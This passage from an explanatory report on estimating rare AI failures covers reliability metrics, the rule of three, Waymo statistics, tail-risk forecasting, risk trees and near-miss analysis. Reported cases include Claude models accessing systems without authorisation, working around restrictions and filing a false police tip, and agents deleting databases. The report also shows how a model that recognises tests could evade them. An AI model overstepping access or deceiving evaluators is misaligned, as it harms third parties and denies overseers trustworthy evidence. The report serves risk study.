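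Total harm can rise even when every kind of failure becomes less frequent per use, if people use AI much more. Trout and colleagues estimate that usage grew about twentyfold between 2023 and 2025, so that incidents quadrupled despite the 80% fall in the rate per use. They suggest that part of the fall came from people learning where AI works reliably. Usage can grow even faster inside a single organisation. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports this pace among OpenAI's researchers, measured by what their usage would cost at the company's public prices. Growth that fast would take about five weeks to cancel a year of improvement at the rate Trout and colleagues estimate. It is unlikely to last long, and one AI company's researchers are not typical users.

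When there are more incidents, the largest one also tends to be more costly. If costs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, four times as many incidents typically make the largest one 2.5 times as costly, even if the average incident is no worse. This may explain some of the growth in severity that Trout and colleagues describe. But it can hardly explain the whole change from a refund on an air fare to lawsuits over deaths, which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

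A more likely cause is that people now trust AI with more important work. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) examines reported incidents in which AI systems may have covertly pursued their own goals. It argues that even if agents' tendency to misbehave stays the same, the harm will grow as organisations give them access to more money and to critical infrastructure. This misbehaviour need not involve a hidden goal. In the most harmful cases the study collected, including deleted databases and an infrastructure outage, the agent may simply have misread its instructions or failed to foresee the effects of its actions.

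## What can testing show about common and rare failures?

Before an organisation gives an AI system more important work, it can test how often the system fails. A few hundred tests are enough for a rough estimate of the rate of an error that occurs in one task in 50. They reveal very little about a failure that occurs in one task in 10 million, so researchers have to estimate its rate indirectly.

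### Measuring common failures

Most researchers test AI agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the percentage that the agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this percentage leaves out much of what makes an agent reliable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

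They scored each model on twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | The agent repeats a task with the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | 3 | It does as well when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | 3 | Its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
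| Safety | 2 | It seldom breaks a constraint, and does little harm when it does |

Consistency matters even when two agents are equally accurate. Suppose a steady agent solves the same 80% of tasks every time, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If they attempt every task five times, the steady agent will solve 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, and the erratic one only 33%. An organisation could give the steady agent the work it does well and keep the rest for people, but it would have to check everything the erratic agent produced.

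Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Over many attempts, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. Its overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when requests were simply reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In recent models, average confidence is closer to the actual success rate, but on GAIA it has not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An adopter therefore cannot rely on an agent's confidence to decide which answers staff should check.

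### The safety score

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall average because averaging would hide rare, severe violations. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three groups and commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including it would raise the average from 0.8 to 0.8475. An agent that never broke a constraint would average 0.85, only 0.0025 higher.

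Even on its own, the safety score can understate severe violations. It gives the worst violation only four times the weight of the mildest, whereas the large loss in the worked example costs 5 million times as much as a minor error. To estimate its expected loss, a firm would have to replace these weights with monetary costs.

On τ-bench, the newest models broke constraints much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were incorrect charges and refunds. Severe violations, such as exposing a customer's data, were rare. An AI model rated the severity, which could introduce errors. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks.

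### How small error rates compound

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failed step ruins the task, the agent has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

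Tests on short tasks can therefore give a misleading impression of how an agent will do on long ones. An agent that finishes 90% of its ten-step tasks seems useful, but at the same error rate per step it would fail at nearly two-thirds of its 100-step tasks. To finish 90% of those, it could make a mistake in no more than about one step in 950.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. If the agent or its user caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, the success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would leave more of the other tasks free of errors.

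Human review can stop an error before it has any effect, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without approval. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### The rule of three

A rare failure usually doesn't occur during testing. A simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a test record of no failures.

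Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

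The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, or even zero, but a small test can rule out only fairly high rates. Running each of τ-bench's 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. A model that committed no severe violations in those runs could still commit them in 2.3% of its tasks, or somewhat more, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

In the worked example, the firm's $50 million losses cost as much as its minor errors if they occur in one task in 250 million, so the firm needs to know whether the actual rate is higher or lower. To show that it is lower, the firm would need to complete 750 million tasks without a large loss, which would take 750 years at 1 million tasks a year. A developer with 1,000 such customers could observe that many tasks in nine months.

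Safe systems often fail this kind of test. If a system's true failure rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing the required tests without a failure. One failure in n tests raises the 95% upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs nearly 60% more tests in total to reach the same conclusion.

The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to log that many hours.

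### Self-driving cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, considered in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. They concluded that it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Their best-known figure is 275 million miles without a death, which would show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. This figure comes from the rule of three and a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as their benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

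Proving that a driverless car is safer than a human driver can take much longer. In 9 billion miles of driving, human drivers would cause about 100 deaths and a car that was 20% safer would cause about 80. Chance would often move the 80 up or down by nine or so, so even 9 billion miles would be only just enough to show the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate the safety of these cars before they went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until very many of them are on the roads.

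Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. They would cause none about 5.2% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes highways, while Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets.

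The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because human drivers cause them more often than deaths. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The company's figures imply that its cars had about three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, so the reduction is probably at least 85%. These figures don't establish whether deaths alone have fallen by as much.

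These results have limits. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concerns that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

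Waymo also combines the records of successive software versions, because it would otherwise have too few crashes to analyse. A rare fault in the newest version could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. AI users have the same problem whenever a developer replaces the model they use, since the old model's clean record may not apply to the new one.

Testers can recreate rare events instead of waiting for them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But such simulations only include the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and a self-driving car could have others.

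### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A tester can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which is impossible with a real traffic situation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such repeated questioning to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model asked 10,000 times how to make chlorine gas might refuse 9,999 times and explain it once. A tester who asked only once would almost certainly see a refusal.

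The method starts with a sample of test queries. For each one, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by collecting many responses to the same query. For one specific response, they can calculate the probability with less computation, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

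They then rank the queries by elicitation probability and measure how fast it rises towards the top. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) should follow a power law when n is large, so every tenfold increase in n should divide −log Q(n) by the same factor. They estimate that factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test and use it to forecast Q(n) for much larger n.

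Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
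| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A test that collected one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate, but it would not have shown that some queries were far more dangerous than others.

The same forecasts give the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each had a one in 10,000 chance of producing it, at least one would do so more than 99.99% of the time.

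#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how likely a model was to reveal the information in response to the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

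When 900 queries were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of these probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

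For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries rather than focusing on the highest. This simpler method was off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Those experiments measured the chance of one exact response, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

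They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

The method could help a developer find risks that will appear only at scale, but it cannot yet establish that a failure is as rare as one in a billion. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 queries would have to cover at least six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but testing it there would have been too expensive.

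It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a query contains a rare combination of instructions. If none of the 1,000 test queries comes close to that combination, their elicitation probabilities won't reveal the danger. Attackers make this more likely because they change their queries when the first ones fail.

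### Looking inside the network

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of bad behaviour without finding an input that causes it. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the previous one. The tester describes the possible inputs as a probability distribution and approximates how each layer changes it. The result is an estimate of the probability that a "catastrophe detector", itself a neural network, would flag the output.

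Suppose the detector flags an action only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible number of tests would find such an input. But if the features always appear together because they have a common cause, the probability is one in 100. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the tester understands how the features are connected.

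The method was still at an early stage when the Alignment Research Center described it. In experiments, it had not outperformed importance sampling, an established technique that draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The researchers also did not know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector.

### Building a rare event from likelier ones

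Nuclear engineers needed to estimate how often reactors would melt down without waiting for meltdowns to happen, so they developed probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of a rare disaster from a chain of more common events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the method's first large-scale use.

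That study combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault and works forwards, branching on whether each safeguard works.

Here is an event tree's worst branch for an imaginary agent that manages a firm's data.

| Event | Probability, given the events above it |
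|---|---|
| The agent misreads a task as an order to delete data | 1 in 10,000 |
| It has permission to delete live data | 1 in 10 |
| The approval step fails to stop it | 1 in 10 |
| The firm cannot restore its backups | 1 in 100 |
| **All four** | **1 in 100 million** |

With 1 million tasks a year, the firm should expect such a loss once a century. To confirm this directly, it would need 300 million tasks without a loss. The links are much easier to test separately. About 100,000 simulated tasks should produce around ten misreadings, and 300 successful trial restorations would support the figure for the backups.

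The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about how the events are connected. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also erased the backups. If the imaginary firm's system worked the same way, the last probability would be 1 instead of one in 100, and the firm should expect the loss every year.

Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent such connections explicitly. However, someone has to supply a probability for every combination of causes. Where no data exist, experts have to estimate these probabilities, and their estimates may be as uncertain as the Delphi panel's.

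AI is harder to analyse in this way than a reactor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a power grid, where engineers can measure how often generators and transformers fail and combine the results. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. A model can also find ways to reach its goal that its designers never considered, so the list of possible failures may change while the system is running.

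Their version therefore requires less precision. Assessors begin with what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which areas of life it could affect. They trace possible paths from these features to harm, and work backwards from each kind of harm to the features that could produce it. For each path, they choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind their choice. Others can then dispute a particular assumption instead of the final number.

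This makes the reasoning easier to check, but it does not show that the estimates are right. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list validating such models among the field's open problems. They also point out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it.

### New uses, unforeseen failures and models that recognise tests

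All these methods assume that the system's future work will resemble the work it was tested on. Suppose a system completes 30 million tests without a severe failure, which gives an upper bound of one in 10 million on its severe failure rate. Users then start giving it a new kind of task, which makes up 1% of its work and fails severely once in 1,000 attempts. The overall rate of severe failures is now one in 100,000, a hundred times the bound.

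Databases move and software tools are updated even when a system's users stay the same, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests after deployment. Waymo's record similarly includes little data on some conditions its cars could face later, such as snow, because none of the cities where it operates gets much of it.

The methods that can assess the rarest failures depend most on somebody having imagined those failures. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues require the tester to name the behaviour in advance, and the Alignment Research Center's method needs a detector that can recognise a catastrophe. A fault tree omits any path that its builders did not think of, which tends to make its risk estimate too low. A count of deaths per mile, by contrast, includes deaths from causes that nobody had imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample room for unknown risks, but there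 is no reliable way to calculate how much.

A model that recognises tests could make all behavioural tests misleading. Suppose a model causes severe harm in one task in 1,000 when it believes nobody is testing it, and behaves perfectly otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will see harm in only one test in 100,000. If they ran 10,000 tests, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and would then conclude the rate was below 0.03%. The rate in ordinary use could be 0.1%, more than three times that limit.

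The Alignment Research Center hopes its method could expose a deceptive model. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it should be more likely than a harmless model to cause a catastrophe in tests, even if the probability is too low for testers to observe one. But this depends on the same unproven estimates.

Records from ordinary use are less vulnerable to this problem, because the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. But organisations can collect them only after exposing people to the risk.

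## Do small failures give warning of large ones?

Ordinary use of an AI system produces thousands of minor errors for every severe failure. If both share causes, adopters who fix minor errors also protect themselves against severe failures, and much of their disagreement with risk managers disappears.

The value of fixing minor errors can depend heavily on how far they share causes with large failures. Suppose the firm in the worked example halves its minor errors by removing their causes, which saves it $100,000 a year. If the same causes lay behind all of its $50 million losses, it would also save $2.5 million a year on those. If they lay behind only 4% of those losses, it would still save another $100,000 a year. With no overlap, the firm would cut its total expected loss by only 2%.

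### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents foreshadow large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the harmless accidents at the base and the major injury at the tip.

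The ratio of minor to serious accidents depends on what people count. In 1969, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies and arrived at 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. Heinrich counted any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as "major", so many of his major injuries were far from fatal.

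US statistics do not fit well with the way many managers read the triangle, as a law under which halving the accidents at the base also halves the deaths at the tip. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 73%, from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 2.4 in 2023. Deaths at work fell only about a third, from about 5.2 to 3.5 per 100,000 workers. The true gap may be smaller, because the Bureau changed how it calculates the death rate and employers may have become less willing to record minor injuries.

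Yorio and Moore (2018) found more support for the triangle in the records of over 25,000 US mining sites, where sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. This link is plausible for mines, since the same machine can bruise one worker and kill another. Whether it holds for AI depends on what causes AI failures, which cannot be determined from cost data alone. A single curve can fit small and large losses, as it roughly did for Apollo's coding sessions, even if they have different causes.

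### Texas City and the airlines

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Vapour escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its US refineries were managing the risk of explosions acceptably.

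Injury rates mostly measure personal safety, such as how often workers fall or hurt their hands. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances contained, and it depends on gauges, valves, maintenance and how a plant starts up and shuts down. A refinery can prevent nearly every sprained ankle without checking whether its level gauges work. An organization using AI could make a similar mistake by treating a fall in its chatbot's factual errors as evidence of safety while its agents still have permission to delete live data.

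In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang compared each major US airline's rate of non-fatal incidents with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. Airlines with more incidents did not have a higher death risk, and if anything their risk was slightly lower.

One possible reason is that careful airlines report more of their incidents. Another is chance, because fatal crashes are so rare. If ten equally safe airlines could each expect one fatal crash in the period studied, about four would have none and about three would have two or more by luck alone. So the comparison cannot show that incidents are unrelated to crashes, but it does show that total incident counts are a poor way to rank airlines by the risk of death.

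### Choosing the right small failures

Earlier failures at Texas City were much better warnings than sprained ankles, because the same kinds of failure were early steps in the sequence that ended in the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the unit's vent stack had seriously leaked flammable material eight times in earlier years, and that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events.

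The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, shows how much the choice of data matters. Hot gas escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed, and O-rings had been damaged on seven of the 24 earlier flights. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern. According to the presidential commission that investigated, the pattern appears only when one includes the undamaged flights. Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C), and O-rings had been damaged on all three earlier launches below 61°F (16°C) but on only four of the 21 warmer ones.

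*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes several catastrophes, including Challenger, in which people knew of the hazard beforehand. It argues that such disasters are seldom freak accidents, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. Another example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted reports of problems.

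But hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators start from a disaster and search backwards, so they nearly always find earlier signs, but they rarely count the other plants that had similar leaks and never exploded. Kroll and colleagues also warn against looking for a single chain of events, because accidents can arise from how parts interact even when every part works as designed. An organisation that tracks only the paths to failure it already knows would miss such accidents.

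### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides which small events at nuclear plants matter by estimating how close they came to damaging a reactor core. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has done this systematically since 1979.

The analysts start from the reports that plants must file and a model of each plant, built from the fault trees and event trees described earlier. For example, if a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, they set the probability of that event to 1, because it has happened, and leave the backup generators and pumps at their usual failure rates. The model then gives the probability that the core would have been damaged. When equipment was faulty but not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the risk of core damage while it lasted.

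An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaving only a thin inner lining. The programme estimated the probability for that event at about six in 1,000. It estimated about one in five for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, so the fire contributed as much risk as 200,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold.

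A score is useful only if somebody acts on it. In September 1977, before the programme existed, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake and about half of the reactor core melted.

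### Counting an AI system's near misses

A firm that uses AI agents could apply the same method. Suppose it records 200 near misses a year and estimates that each had a one in 5,000 chance of becoming a severe failure. It should expect 200 × 1/5,000 = 0.04 severe failures a year, or one every 25 years. By the rule of three, it would need 75 years without a severe failure to show directly that the rate was no higher than 0.04 a year.

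If a severe failure costs $50 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year, or $10,000 for each near miss. Preventing a near miss would therefore be worth up to $10,000, even if the near miss itself cost nothing to fix.

The count of 200 near misses is fairly reliable, since it would usually vary by chance by only about 14 in a given year. The one in 5,000 chance that a near miss becomes severe is much less certain. If it were one in 500, the firm should expect a severe failure every two and a half years. The average can also be misleading if a few cases are far more dangerous than the rest. If 199 of the near misses had a one in a million chance of becoming severe and the other had a one in 25 chance, the expected number of severe failures would still be about 0.04 a year, but nearly all of the risk would come from one event.

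The hypothetical data-management agent from the previous section shows where such probabilities could come from. Each year, it misread 100 of its million tasks as orders to delete data.

| How far the failure got | Events per year | Chance of a permanent loss from there | Expected permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the task | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| It also had permission to delete live data | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
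| The approval step also failed | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

Each row gives the same answer, so the firm can count near misses at any stage. Early stages provide more events, but the estimate depends on more assumptions about the remaining safeguards. At the last stage, the firm only has to estimate the reliability of the backups, but with one event a year the count is very uncertain. Adding the rows together would count the same risk three times.

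The estimate also rises when staff simply get better at spotting near misses, even if the agent has become no more dangerous.

### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Some of the best-documented AI near misses come from a developer's own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways the company had not intended. For example, they worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form that they should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

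Anthropic nevertheless suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The damage so far would hardly justify this, so Anthropic was probably thinking about what similar actions could lead to. But it already knew of the more severe incidents, and might not have reacted as strongly to the mild cases alone.

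Outsiders cannot estimate the rate of severe failures from these cases because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared.

People may also disagree about how minor a failure is. In one case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

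The mild cases did not give early warning, because Anthropic looked for severe ones first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic did not discover until August, even though it was severe.

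Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four 5% of the time. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

The four incidents provide some evidence of shared causes. Anthropic found that, to varying degrees across the incidents, Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model with these tendencies might do trivial damage on one website and serious damage on another. But all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. Correcting that error could have prevented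 all four without changing the model's tendencies.

### What incident databases record and miss

Public databases could help organisations learn from one another's near misses. The OECD's monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts cases of near harm. Both depend heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain events that journalists heard about and thought worth reporting.

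Near misses rarely meet that standard. Excluding research demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities, the Agent Incident Registry described earlier contains only 23 records without actual harm. Harmful cases outnumber these by almost eight to one, whereas Heinrich's triangle has 300 harmless accidents for every major injury. Agents probably have far more near misses than that, but almost none of them reach the registry.

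An entry may also leave out part of the cause. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments. The entry is dated 1 September, eight days before Anthropic published its findings about Claude's tendencies, and covers only the three incidents known at the time. A reader who relied on it might fix a test environment's configuration without considering the model's behaviour.

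Databases also omit the tasks that went well, just as NASA's managers left out the flights without O-ring damage. A list of 50 failures by agents with access to payments might mean that such access is dangerous, or only that many agents have it. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Incident counts may therefore be as misleading for comparing developers as they were for comparing airlines.

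### Severe failures with no mild form

Some researchers expect smaller failures to reveal which AI systems are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will not let a system make important decisions until it has worked reliably in less critical settings. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. On this view, a system that lacked common sense would fail long before anyone gave it control of anything vital.

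Small failures can give warning of large ones when a failure has a mild form that is much more common than its severe form. If the mild form occurs 20 times as often, at a steady rate, there is a 95% chance (20/21) that a mild case will come first. But if people notice only one mild case in 20, the chance of a warning falls to 50%.

The argument also depends on organisations increasing a system's access only as it proves reliable. Many may do so, but the companies whose agents deleted their databases had given those agents dangerous permissions too early. Anthropic's cases are mixed evidence, because the company restricted its models after they misbehaved, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but only after several had entered other organisations' systems.

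A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer takes the opposing view in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI far more capable than people. The essay expresses only its author's opinion. The engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in the normal course of work, from hidden ones, which they do not. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. Similarly, a refinery valve stuck open may cause no trouble until somebody urgently needs to close it.

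Failures in spares, safety devices and backups may have no mild form, because they have no effect until an emergency. Owners can find some of them earlier by checking a spare tyre, or by closing a shut-off valve or restoring a backup as a test.

Trials work less well on a system that behaves differently when someone is checking it. Developers use tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and any deception they catch is an evident failure. The engineer warns that training the model until it passes also rewards it for recognising the tests or deceiving more skilfully, which can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers would then observe fewer failures while the danger stayed the same or grew.

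Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and advances in AI improve detection as well as deception. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safeguards outside the model, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure, to limit the damage if detection fails. How well this works will depend on whether detection keeps up with the models, and on whether organisations keep safeguards that slow their work.

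Some people argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to calculate from. Near misses can serve as those events for accidents like data loss, which organisations narrowly avoid every year. But a failure with no mild form produces no near misses, so a year without them would look the same whether the failure's probability was zero or one in ten.

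## When do small failures add up to a large loss?

Minor failures can add up to a large loss even if no severe failure follows them. Sometimes this happens because there are very many of them, and sometimes because they share a cause and happen together, which can overwhelm the people who would normally fix them.

Many small failures can add up to a large loss, but the total is predictable if the failures are independent. The firm in the worked example makes about 20,000 minor errors a year, each costing $10. If the errors are independent, their annual cost will be within about $2,800 of $200,000 in 19 years out of 20, so the firm can budget for it. Correlated failures, which tend to happen together because they share a cause, are much harder to budget for.

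### How correlation widens the range

Suppose an AI system makes n decisions and each has a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are related. The correlation between two errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If the average correlation across all pairs of decisions is ρ, the variance of the total number of errors is:

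np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

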